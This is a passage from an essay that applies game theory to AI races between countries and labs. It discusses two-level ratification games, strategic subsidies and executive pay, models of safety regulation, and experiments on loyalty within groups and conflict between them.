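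Suppose an election or a lobbying campaign moves the ratifier's ideal to 1, so the ratifier rejects any limit above 2. Suppose also that inspectors can verify only limits of 3 or higher, because small breaches of a weaker limit look like ordinary business. No limit is then both ratifiable and verifiable, so there is no deal. A modeller who treated the negotiator as the only player would predict a deal, because a negotiator whose ideal is 6 prefers every limit on the scale to none.

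A model with the ratifier as the only player would give the right answer in that case. But it would be misleading when the ratifier's ideal is 3, because it would represent the country as wanting a limit of 3 when its negotiator is asking for 6 and can get 6 ratified.

The risk of failed ratification also makes governments' promises harder to trust, a problem most race models leave out. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, where it cannot deliver what it promised. The prisoner's dilemma covers only the voluntary kind. At Bonn, the negotiators worried far more that Carter would fail to get his energy policy approved than that he would cheat.

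In the race table with a common hazard of L = 1.5, the game is a stag hunt, and a player who is sure that the rival will pace should pace too. But suppose the player has to act before knowing whether the rival's legislature will ratify the deal, and that the rival will race if it does not. If p is the chance of ratification, pacing is worth 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and racing is worth 2.5p − (1 − p), so pacing is better only if p is above one half. Two leaders who believe each other completely could still end up racing because each doubts that the other's legislature will ratify.

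### When weakness at home helps abroad

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, because one who can truthfully say that the people at home would never accept the other side's terms may get better ones. Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and political scientists call it the Schelling conjecture. Putnam recounts that American negotiators warned Panama several times that the canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

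The speed-limit example shows when this helps. We add a foreign government whose ideal is 9 and assume that, without a ratifier, the two sides would split the difference between 6 and 9.

| Ratifier's ideal | Highest limit it accepts | Result | Distance from the negotiator's ideal of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratifier | Not applicable | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | No deal, since verification needs at least 3 | 6 |

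A moderately reluctant ratifier gets the negotiator exactly the limit he or she wanted and leaves the foreign government worse off. If the highest limit the ratifier will accept is below 4.5, the negotiator does worse than with no ratifier, and a very reluctant ratifier prevents any deal.

The result also depends on which side wants the stricter limit. If the foreign government's ideal were 4, the two sides would settle on 5 without a ratifier, and a ratifier that blocked strict limits could only move the deal below 5. A president who wants a stricter limit than China does therefore gains nothing from a reluctant Senate and would need senators who reject weak deals.

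Putnam offered the two tables as a metaphor and hoped that others would develop it into a formal model. Humphreys reviews the attempts in *Strategic Ratification*, including Iida (1993) on two-level games with uncertainty and Milner and Rosendorff (1997) on how elections and divided government constrain trade agreements. Humphreys credits Hammond and Prins (1999) with showing that a ratifier whose only role is to rule out some deals can help or hurt either negotiator, or both.

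Humphreys objects that most of these models make the ratifier too passive, because it compares the proposed deal only with the status quo and ignores the possibility of a better offer later. In Humphreys's model, negotiators take turns making proposals, and the ratifier can reject a proposal and wait for a better one. The conjecture then holds much more widely, even when everybody prefers any deal to none.

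One of the paper's examples is a negotiation over how to divide a dollar. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent for both negotiators. Under the standard formula, the first to propose gives the other 47 cents. Now suppose the second negotiator needs approval from a ratifier who gets a small cut of that side's share, and for whom each round of delay reduces the cut's value by only 1 per cent. Humphreys's formula implies that the first negotiator must give up 91 cents, because the ratifier would rather wait than accept less. If the ratifier gets no cut, it has no effect.

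A negotiator benefits from a ratifier who takes a hard line on the issues that divide the two governments, but not from one with separate demands on issues where the governments agree. Suppose both presidents are content to leave soybean purchases unchanged, but senators from farming states want China to buy more. China could win those senators' support by buying more soybeans, without conceding anything on AI.

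The exceptions to Humphreys's result may be more relevant to AI than the result itself. A ratifier can leave both negotiators worse off when they are very impatient and have few ways to divide the gains. Leaders who think superintelligence is close have reason to be impatient, and a full pause is hard to divide.

Both sides may also have constraints at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that a highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal if the other side's constraint is only low or medium, as Schelling's argument suggests. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. Real negotiations offer some support for Schelling's argument. Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. But rivals in an AI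 race may know less about each other's institutions than trade partners usually do, and they may have less time for another round of talks.

### Games inside other games

In *Nested Games*, Tsebelis (1990) considers why politicians sometimes appear to act against their own interests. He argues that the observer is watching one game while the politician is playing several, so a choice that looks bad in that one game may be the best one across all of them.

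The Finnish presidential election of 1956 shows how this works. An electoral college of 300 chose among three candidates, and the top two went through to a second round. The Communists wanted Urho Kekkonen to win, yet 42 of their 56 electors voted for the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, whom they disliked intensely. Their votes eliminated the conservative Juho Kusti Paasikivi, who would have beaten Kekkonen in a second round. Kekkonen then defeated Fagerholm by 151 votes to 149.

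The Socialists could have stopped this by withdrawing Fagerholm, which would have given the presidency to Paasikivi, whom they preferred to Kekkonen. But their leaders would have had to explain to party activists why they were abandoning a successful candidate. The Communist leaders had similar options in the electoral college but faced a different game within their party. They had no such problem with activists, since Kekkonen was not their own party's candidate and their members were used to obeying.

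Tsebelis represents this by letting events in one arena change the payoffs in another, and the same method can be applied to the race table. At L = 1.5, a government gains 0.5 by matching its rival, whether the rival paces or races. Suppose pacing also hurts the governing party at home, perhaps because investors and defence hawks turn against it. If this lowers its payoff from pacing by more than 0.5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. An analyst who looked only at the international game could not explain why a government raced against a rival it knew to be pacing. If voters instead reward pacing by more than 0.5, pacing becomes the better choice even against a racing rival.

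Tsebelis describes a second kind of nested game, in which players try to change the rules. A lobbying campaign to take away American states' power to make AI law would be an example, since it concerns who makes later decisions.

The weakness of this approach is that an imaginative analyst can always find another arena in which a strange decision makes sense, so no decision could prove the explanation wrong. Tsebelis guards against this by saying in advance which conditions should change the payoffs. For French elections, he uses the balance of forces in each constituency to predict how well allied parties will transfer votes to each other. Anyone who explains an AI policy by domestic politics should likewise be able to say beforehand whose support the leader needs and what would lose it.

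### Chinese domestic politics

Putnam criticised a model by Robert Axelrod in which the American president sought approval at home while the Soviet leadership faced no domestic constraint. It is easy to make the same mistake about China. Putnam's theory applies even without democracy, as long as somebody's cooperation is necessary. For example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930.

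A Chinese leader who agreed to limit AI would probably need some cooperation from the armed forces, the ministries that promote industry, the local governments that compete for investment, and the AI companies. These groups might be unable to reject an agreement openly, but some could carry it out half-heartedly. US officials would find it hard to tell this from deliberate cheating.

In Putnam's theory, leaders who have more freedom from domestic pressure have larger win-sets, so they can accept a wider range of agreements, but they are less convincing when they say that domestic opposition prevents them from conceding more. If Xi Jinping has as much freedom as many outsiders assume, he could sign agreements that an American president could not get through the Senate, but he would find it harder to win concessions by pointing to opposition at home. That assumption may be wrong. Even at Bonn,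 where the governments were allies and their politics were fairly open, the negotiators usually misjudged one another's domestic situations.

The Chinese government's relationship with its companies may also differ from the American government's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push large technology companies towards core technologies, including AI. On that account, the government shaped the companies' goals at least as much as the companies shaped the government's.

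Putnam uses the word "reverberation" for foreign pressure that changes opinion at home. He thinks it usually helps an agreement, but is more likely to cause a backlash when people see the source as an adversary. This is another reason the Bonn summit is an imperfect guide to talks between the United States and China. An American demand for caution could weaken the Chinese officials who already favour it, and a Chinese demand could do the same in Washington. Reverberation also makes domestic politics depend on what happens abroad, so a modeller cannot work out each country's domestic politics first and then feed the result into an international game.

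Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, a former Trump administration official said, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI", according to a Politico report cited in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026). The remark could mean one of three things, each of which would need a different remedy: the two win-sets do not overlap, they overlap only on limits that nobody can verify, or one of the leaders does not want a deal.

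### Companies at both tables

An AI company can influence which treaties its government is able to sign, and one of its best arguments is the threat of a foreign rival. Abiri reports that OpenAI, in a March 2025 submission to the US government, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote in its submission that policy decisions would settle a "global AI competition".

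Lobbyists made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that China must not get the upper hand. Politicians say similar things without prompting from companies. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that America should beat China by out-innovating it and should not burden developers with European-style rules.

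In the speed-limit example, such a campaign could move the ratifier's ideal from 3 to 1 without the companies having to persuade the negotiator. The campaign could also shrink the other side's win-set, because Chinese officials who want to go faster can point to American speeches as evidence that the United States is racing. Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires.

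Some companies take part in domestic bargaining in more than one country. Putnam mentions mining corporations that the home and host governments both consult privately about the same concession. A chipmaker with customers in the United States and China could be in a similar position, and might oppose a limit in both countries for the same commercial reason.

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that the race matters, but thinks deregulation would not help, partly because no lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In support, he cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous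 Fiction* (2025), a study of the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, among works that challenge the arms-race narrative.

But a company that benefits from an argument may still be right. Abiri's own figures show that China is close behind, and in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a close follower leads the front-runner to cut precautions. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. This strongly suggests that the rivalry is real, and Arbel and Tokson do not deny it. They think an American lead is worth having, but they say that the competition has no end point and that the lead does not justify abandoning ordinary regulation. They argue that without the race, labs would lose both a real pressure to neglect safety and "a convenient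 alibi" for doing so.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire argues for both domestic safety regulation and the largest possible American lead over China. He expects voters to demand action as AI disrupts their lives. In Putnam's terms, that would make keeping the status quo riskier for politicians and could enlarge the American win-set. But voters who want strict rules for American labs may not trust an agreement with Beijing.

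A two-level model suggests one way to tell how much of a company's opposition to regulation comes from fear of a foreign rival. If a lab opposes a domestic speed limit on AI development only because Chinese labs would ignore it, the lab should be willing to support the same limit in a treaty that binds both countries and lets inspectors verify compliance. The lab might reasonably doubt the inspectors, but if it would oppose the treaty even with inspections it trusted, fear of Chinese competition was not its only reason for opposing the domestic limit.

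## Governments and boards that set the terms on which firms compete

A government that negotiates over AI needs some cooperation from its labs, but it also has power over them. It can set subsidies, taxes, fines and licensing rules before the labs decide how fast to develop AI. A company's board has similar power over the executives it hires. Economists model this kind of power with leader–follower (Stackelberg) games, in which one player commits first and the others respond.

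Analysts solve such a game by starting with the last move. Before the government in the earlier race table chooses its fine for racing, it works out how the labs would respond. A fine above 2 makes both labs pace, and one between 1 and 2 leaves them in a stag hunt. If mutual pacing is worth 5 to the government and each unit of the fine loses it 1 in political support, a fine just above 2 leaves it almost 3 better off. If each unit loses it 3, that fine is not worth imposing. A fine just above 1 would still leave it almost 2 better off, but only if the labs trust each other enough to pace.

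All this depends on the government's commitment to the fine, because labs will ignore a fine they expect it to waive once they have raced. Game theorists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players make only threats and promises they would want to carry out when the time came.

### Subsidies for national champions

Governments often help their own companies against foreign rivals at taxpayers' expense. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984; journal version 1985) showed how this can benefit the country as a whole. In the model, two firms from different countries make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each government sets a subsidy per unit, and then the firms choose how much to produce.

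Suppose the price minus the unit cost is 12 − x − y, where x is the home firm's output and y is the foreign firm's. The home firm earns x(12 − x − y), so its best output is (12 − y)/2. Similarly, the foreign firm's best output is (12 − x)/2. Without subsidies, each firm produces 4 and earns 16.

Now the home government pays its firm 3 per unit. The firm's best output rises to (15 − y)/2, so the home firm produces 6 units and the foreign firm produces 3. The home firm makes 3 per unit from buyers and 3 from the government, for a total of 36. Taxpayers paid 18 of that, so the country is left with 18, 2 more than before. The foreign country gets 9.

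The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. The country gains because the foreign firm cuts its output from 4 to 3. The home firm could not have achieved this just by announcing that it would produce 6. If the foreign firm had believed the announcement and cut back to 3, the home firm would have done better to produce 4.5. The subsidy makes the larger output believable. Brander and Spencer prove that the best subsidy leads the home firm to produce what it would choose if it could commit to its output first.

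The foreign government can do the same, and if both pay 3, each firm produces 5 and each country is left with 10. This table lists country A first and accounts for the firms' responses.

| | B pays nothing | B pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays nothing** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **A pays 3** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two governments, and it comes entirely from how their firms compete. If the governments can choose subsidies of any size, each settles on 2.4 and gets 11.52, still well below 16.

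In a companion paper from 1983, Spencer and Brander let governments subsidise research, which is closer to the case of AI. Governments commit to subsidies first, then firms choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Similarly, subsidies help a country that acts alone and harm the producing countries when they all use them. Leahy and Neary's *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy Without Government Commitment* finds that both the subsidies and the country's gain are smaller when the government cannot commit in advance. The country does worst when its government breaks its word and its firms expected it to.

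Output is only an analogy for the speed of AI development. When both governments subsidise exports, buyers in the third country pay less, and with these numbers they gain more than the two producing countries lose. A subsidy race in ordinary goods can therefore benefit the world overall. Faster AI development also benefits its users sooner, but it may endanger everyone.

A shared hazard can change the governments' game. Suppose each unit of output also gives each country an expected loss of h, which the firms ignore. Total output is 8 without subsidies, 9 with one and 10 with two, so every subsidy adds h to each country's loss. If h is below 1, the dilemma remains, and if h is above 2, neither government subsidises. Between these values, each government wants to subsidise only if the other does not. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each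 other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the earlier race table, moderate danger produced a stag hunt, in which trust is enough to sustain restraint. Trust does not sustain restraint here, because a government that is sure the other will not subsidise will choose to subsidise.

### Executives who are paid for growth

A board can change its executives' incentives much as these governments change those of their firms. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) considers owners who reward managers for output as well as profit. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) considers rewards for sales revenue as well as profit, and points out the similarity to Brander and Spencer's governments. Economists call it strategic delegation when an owner hires someone with different goals because of the effect on a rival.

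A manager whose pay depends partly on sales acts as if costs were lower than they are, which has the same effect on output as a subsidy. If the unit cost in the example above is 12 and a manager's pay depends 80 per cent on profit and 20 per cent on sales, the manager acts as if the unit cost were 9.6, just as with a subsidy of 2.4. Fershtman and Judd's formula implies that both owners would choose these weights. Each firm then produces 4.8 and its profit falls from 16 to 11.52, as it did when the two governments chose their subsidies freely.

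The owners in this model care only about profit, but their firms do not maximise it. An analyst who treated each firm as a unitary profit-seeking actor would wrongly predict an output of 4, even knowing exactly what the owners want. If speed in AI development is analogous to output in this model, a lab whose board ties executives' pay to user numbers or capability test scores might race harder than one that ties pay to profit alone, and its board might have chosen this deliberately.

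The theory assumes that a rival's managers know about the pay scheme, since a secret bonus cannot make them back off. It also applies mainly to industries with a few large firms, because a monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. Frontier AI has few enough firms for the theory to apply, but Chopin's study of other industries, *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, could not confirm its predictions. Chopin estimated that pay at most firms rose with profit, while the effect of sales varied a great deal between firms and industries.

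### Whether a rival backs off

Aggressive subsidies and bonuses work in these models because the rival responds by producing less. Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, showed that when firms compete on price, the government should generally tax its own firm instead of subsidizing it.

Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and has no costs. Each charges 4 and earns 32. If the home government taxes its firm 0.75 per unit, the firm raises its price to 4.40, and the foreign firm raises its own to 4.10. The home country then gets 32.12, counting the tax revenue, and the foreign country gets 33.62 without doing anything. If the foreign government also imposes the tax, each country gets 33.75. If one country alone subsidised its firm by 0.75 per unit, both firms would cut prices and that country would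 get 31.32. Each government therefore does better by taxing, whatever the other does, and when both tax, both countries gain because buyers pay higher prices.

Fershtman and Judd find the same reversal for boards. Under price competition, owners penalise managers for sales, and both firms earn more. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, partly answer this objection. If owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, for instance by tying pay to the rival's profit as well as their own firm's, the outcome is the same whether the firms compete on price or quantity. This helps the theory of boards more than the case for subsidies, because a simple payment per unit gives a government much less control.

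When one lab speeds up, its rival may slow down or speed up too. The same question arises for exporters, although labs do not choose speed in the way that exporters choose prices or quantities. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who were behind chose the fast, unsafe step more often. In Gan's model, too, when one lab slows down, the others slow down somewhat. If real labs behave like this, a government that subsidises speed will prompt its rival to speed up, and a government that slows its own lab will prompt its rival to slow down somewhat.

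By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites models of research races from the 1980s in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. People who want the United States to build a decisive lead over China seem to be counting on a similar effect. A close follower may speed up while a distant one gives up, in which case a subsidy would have opposite effects depending on the size of the gap. Chinese labs are currently close behind, so discouragement looks like the less likely response.

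The case for subsidies also depends on each country having only one firm. Brander and Spencer note that additional domestic firms weaken it, and in the quantity example a second one removes it. If the home country has two firms and the foreign country has one, each firm produces 3. The home country then produces 6 and the foreign country 3, the same as under the best subsidy with one firm each. With three or more home firms, the home country produces more than is in its own interest, and its government would do better to tax them. The United States has several frontier labs, so on this reasoning their rivalry with one another may already push them faster than even a purely self-interested American government would want.

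Grossman and Dixit (1986), in *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, find another reason for caution. When several similar industries depend on the same scarce input, the best policy can be to subsidise none of them, because helping one takes the input from the rest. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the best trade policy can also reverse when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Brander and Spencer themselves warned that public money may cost society more than its face value, and that a plausible national argument for subsidies would invite companies to lobby for them.

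### Rules for developers

Most game-theoretic work on AI regulation is about safety within one market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and another company, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, after which the developer invests, followed by the specialist.

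In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
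| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule in the second row changes the outcome even though the companies were already exceeding it. The developer now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 even without help. The specialist can do this alone and still make a tiny profit, so it will stay in the market. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety and collects half the revenue. Without the rule, a developer that spent nothing on safety would have received a product with a safety level of only 0.25 and earned less.

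A weaker rule can do more damage. With these numbers, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce final safety to 0.38, although a minimum of 0.37 would have no effect because the developer would rather keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some minimum that reduces safety. A minimum above 0.5 that applies only to the specialist raises safety, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

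The third row shows why companies might ask for regulation. Each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so both invest too little. Both would gain if they invested more, but the specialist moves last and would break a promise to do so. Binding minimums for both companies solve this problem, and in the example they double the level of safety and raise both payoffs.

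The backfiring result may not hold in a more competitive market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which several competing firms use one provider's AI model, and finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety at either stage. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to the lack of competition among the firms that use the model in their analysis. But very strict standards reduce profits, and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considers only lesser failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, and not catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues' result also concerns safety that customers pay for. Both papers are therefore of little help in analysing a lab whose customers are satisfied but whose next training run endangers people who aren't customers.

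In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) come closer to that problem by modelling two firms that choose whether to deploy an AI system now or test it first. An unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, and the firm would pay for only part of the harm. The advantage of being first can make both firms deploy too early. If testing is unreliable, they can also deploy too late, because each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

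Choi and colleagues work out how much liability would align a single firm's interests with society's. The firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' gain. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. Full liability would make the firm too cautious in that case, since it would pay for all of the harm but receive a third of the benefit. With two firms, liability alone is not enough, because each still wants to be first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

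### Regulators who adapt

Leader–follower games assume that the government knows how firms will respond. Evolutionary models drop this assumption. Their players copy whatever has worked for others, and the modeller calculates which behaviour spreads. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model an AI race in which developers can follow safety procedures or skip them. Those who skip them work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

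When a large prize is close, developers that all skip safety procedures finish s times sooner but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Developers as a group are better off with safety if s(1 − p) is less than 1. But a careful developer gets nothing if a careless one finishes first, so carelessness can spread even when it leaves everyone worse off. Imitation favours safety only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1. For s = 1.5, safety is better for the group when the setback risk is above 33 per cent, but imitation favours it only above 78 per cent.

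Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers become careful without regulation, and below it, regulation would hold back progress that benefits them. The thresholds stay the same when a setback harms the other developers too. But the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race, which would justify regulation at lower levels of risk. For example, a 30 per cent risk might be a reasonable gamble for a company if only its product could fail, but not if the failure could be a disaster for the public.

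This model represents regulation only as a fixed probability of being caught. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats regulators as players, alongside developers and users. Regulators decide whether to carry out costly enforcement, developers decide whether to build trustworthy systems, and users decide whether to rely on them. If regulators gain nothing from doing their job well, they stop doing it, and both safe development and users' trust collapse. Governments can prevent this by rewarding effective regulators. Users can also prevent it by trusting AI only where regulators are effective, if enforcement is not too expensive.

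This model is fully multi-level, because the regulators who set the developers' payoffs have payoffs of their own. But pressure from users works best when users are the people at risk. Refusing to use a chatbot, for example, doesn't protect a person from an accident in the laboratory that built it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers this research, lists among its open questions when users' decisions slow a risky race and when they speed it up.

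### Rival states with labs of their own

None of these regulators faces a foreign government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is hard beyond its borders. Brander and Spencer's model illustrates how much the border matters. If one government taxes its firm 3 per unit, that firm cuts its output from 4 to 2, but the foreign firm expands from 4 to 5, so total output falls only from 8 to 7. The taxing country gets 10 and the other gets 25. If both governments impose the tax, total output falls to 6 and each country gets 18, compared with 16 when neither taxes.

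Opponents of domestic AI regulation tend to describe the first case, and supporters of a treaty the second. The same model covers both, and the two sides could argue about its assumption that the foreign firm expands when the home firm cuts back. If foreign labs also cut back somewhat, a country that acts alone achieves more and loses less than the model predicts.

Few models from 2026 seem to include both rival states and their labs as players. Gan models only labs and leaves verified restraint between countries to a companion paper. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) includes government subsidies for computing power, but its players are one AI provider and two firms that build on the provider's model. It focuses mainly on what consumers gain.

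*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary regulator to help labs slow down together, but leaves national AI programmes as an open problem. A government could bypass the regulator by building AI itself, or it could press or pay its own labs to ignore the regulator. A lab that would join the scheme in a model with only labs might therefore stay out if its government changed the payoffs.

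## When loyalty to a group harms everyone: people, labs and countries

Governments and boards can change how fast a lab moves by changing its payoffs, but the people who do the work have their own payoffs. An engineer who gives up a weekend to help beat a rival lab bears that loss alone, but every colleague shares the benefit of winning. *Intergroup Conflict*, by the psychologist Gary Bornstein (2002; journal version 2003), groups conflicts with this structure into a family of "team games", in which the best choice for a person, for that person's group and for everyone can differ.

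### Two groups of three

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, two groups compete. In this example, each group has three members, and each member has 2 points to keep or contribute. Contributing them gives 1 point to every member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 1 point from every member of the rival group.

Contributing costs a person 2 and returns 1, so a selfish person keeps the money whatever the others do. For the person's group as a whole, the same contribution costs 2 and brings in 3, so its members do best if they all contribute, whatever the other group does. But each contribution also takes 3 from the rival group, which leaves the six people 2 worse off in total. Each person ends with 2 if nobody contributes, but with 0 if everybody does, because the gains and losses between the groups cancel.

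A modeller who treated each group as a single actor would write this table, which lists the payoff to each member of A, then to each member of B.

| | B's members keep | B's members contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A's members keep** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A's members contribute** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the modeller would predict that everybody contributes and ends with 0. Six selfish individuals would each free ride, meaning they would leave the contributing to others, and all would end with 2 even though none of them was trying to make peace.

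Loyalty can remove this protection. Suppose each person values a gain of 1 to a teammate as much as a gain of w to themselves. A contribution is then worth 1 + 2w to the person who makes it, so people contribute if w is above one half. They need only ignore the other group, not dislike it. If they also give a weight of v to each rival's losses, a contribution is worth 1 + 2w − 3v. Even people who care about their teammates as much as themselves then won't contribute if v is above one third.

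*Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, by De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, reviews research showing that cooperation within a group can intensify conflict between groups. A lab whose staff are devoted to one another and to its mission may therefore race harder than one whose staff mostly look after themselves. A country may race harder when its labs and officials feel part of a national effort. A model with one player per lab or country has no variable for cohesion, so a modeller cannot use it to study the effects of rising cohesion.

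This assumes that contributions hurt the rival group. If staff worked with the same devotion on safety research, and their lab published it, their loyalty would help everyone.

### When teammates can talk

Conversation is one way to build loyalty. Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, studied its effect on 120 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. A lottery split each set of six students into two teams of three, in separate rooms. They played a version of the game for 60 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Each person earned 5 points a round if nobody contributed and 3 if everybody did. In ten of the twenty sets, teammates could talk to one another before every round. Nobody could talk to the other team.

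When players could not talk, they contributed 25 per cent of the time, and the rate fell as the game went on. Goren and Bornstein attributed the decline to individual players gradually learning that contributing was unprofitable.

With conversation, the average was 63 per cent, but the ten sessions varied widely. In four, both teams eventually stopped contributing. In three, nearly everybody contributed, and the other three fell in between. During the second half of the game, teams in the peaceful sessions earned at least 85 per cent of the extra points that peace could bring, while those in all-out conflict earned 11 per cent or less.

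The peaceful teams made competitive remarks about the other team about as often as everyone else did, but they retaliated consistently. They contributed 4 per cent of the time when nobody on the other team had contributed in the last round, and 86 per cent of the time when at least one person had.

Teams that made peace usually began by going from three contributors to none in one round. Smaller reductions mostly failed. In one session, a team went from three contributors to one and the other team followed, but the truce later collapsed into full conflict. Goren and Bornstein suggest that a small reduction can look like one teammate letting the others down. A team that thinks its rival is losing its cohesion does best to press its advantage. A group may therefore need to be cohesive to make peace as well as to fight.

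By the same reasoning, a lab that slows down slightly may just appear to have staff or budget problems, which gives a rival no reason to slow down too. If a united lab halted a whole class of training runs, its rivals would be less likely to misread the decision and would expect the lab to be able to start again. Cohesion could therefore make either a race or a pause more extreme. But four peaceful sessions, among students who earned about nine dollars each, are weak evidence about which is more likely. Unlike the teams in these sessions, real labs and governments can also talk to their rivals.

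Free riding also depends on how a group wins. *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games* (Bornstein, Erev and Goren, 1994) compared the intergroup prisoner's dilemma with a game in which the group with more contributors wins a prize, so that one person's contribution can decide the result. People were twice as likely to contribute in the second game, and their contribution rate stayed about the same over the rounds. If staff believe that the first lab to reach AGI will take everything and that the race is close, selfishness may slow their work less than the intergroup prisoner's dilemma suggests.

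### Helping teammates without hurting rivals

People who contribute in Bornstein's game might want to help their own group or hurt the other one, and the game can't distinguish between these motives. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) adds a second way to contribute that helps the contributor's group just as much without hurting the other group.

Participants put almost all of their contributions into this harmless option. When teammates could talk beforehand, they gave more to it but no more to the option that hurt the other group. With the numbers used above, if all six people choose the harmless option, each ends with 3, compared with 2 if they all keep their money. Loyalty leaves everyone with 0 in the original game, but it makes everyone better off when people can help their own group without hurting the other.

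*Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* (2014) reports two further laboratory experiments in which people contributed to conflict without being motivated by hatred of the other group. But groups formed in a laboratory have little history that could cause resentment. For *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues had 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce rivalry, play the original game in teams of three. They measured how generous each fan was towards fellow fans and, separately, how they would divide money between a fellow fan and a rival one. Fans who were more generous to their own side contributed more, as did those who favoured it more strongly over the rivals. These two measures, together with age and gender, explained only about 12 per cent of the variation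 in contributions.

Across their studies, Böhm and colleagues also found that people's favouritism depended on the outside group. Researchers at an American lab might be friendly towards another American lab but hostile towards a Chinese one, and could then support a pause in the domestic race while opposing one in the race with the Chinese lab.

Staff at AI labs can also help their lab in harmless ways, such as making products more reliable or publishing safety work. But people in the experiment could help their group without beating anybody, whereas a lab that wants to be first can succeed only if its rivals fail. How much loyalty goes into harmless work probably depends on how much the lab's leaders, investors and government care about being first.

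### Fighting colleagues and rivals at once

Members of a group also compete with one another for promotion, credit or computing power, which leaves them less time to compete with rival groups. In Johannes Münster's *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (2004; journal version 2007), each person divides one unit of time between producing things, fighting teammates for a larger share of the output, and fighting the other group for a larger share. "Fighting" means any effort to get more without producing more, such as lobbying.

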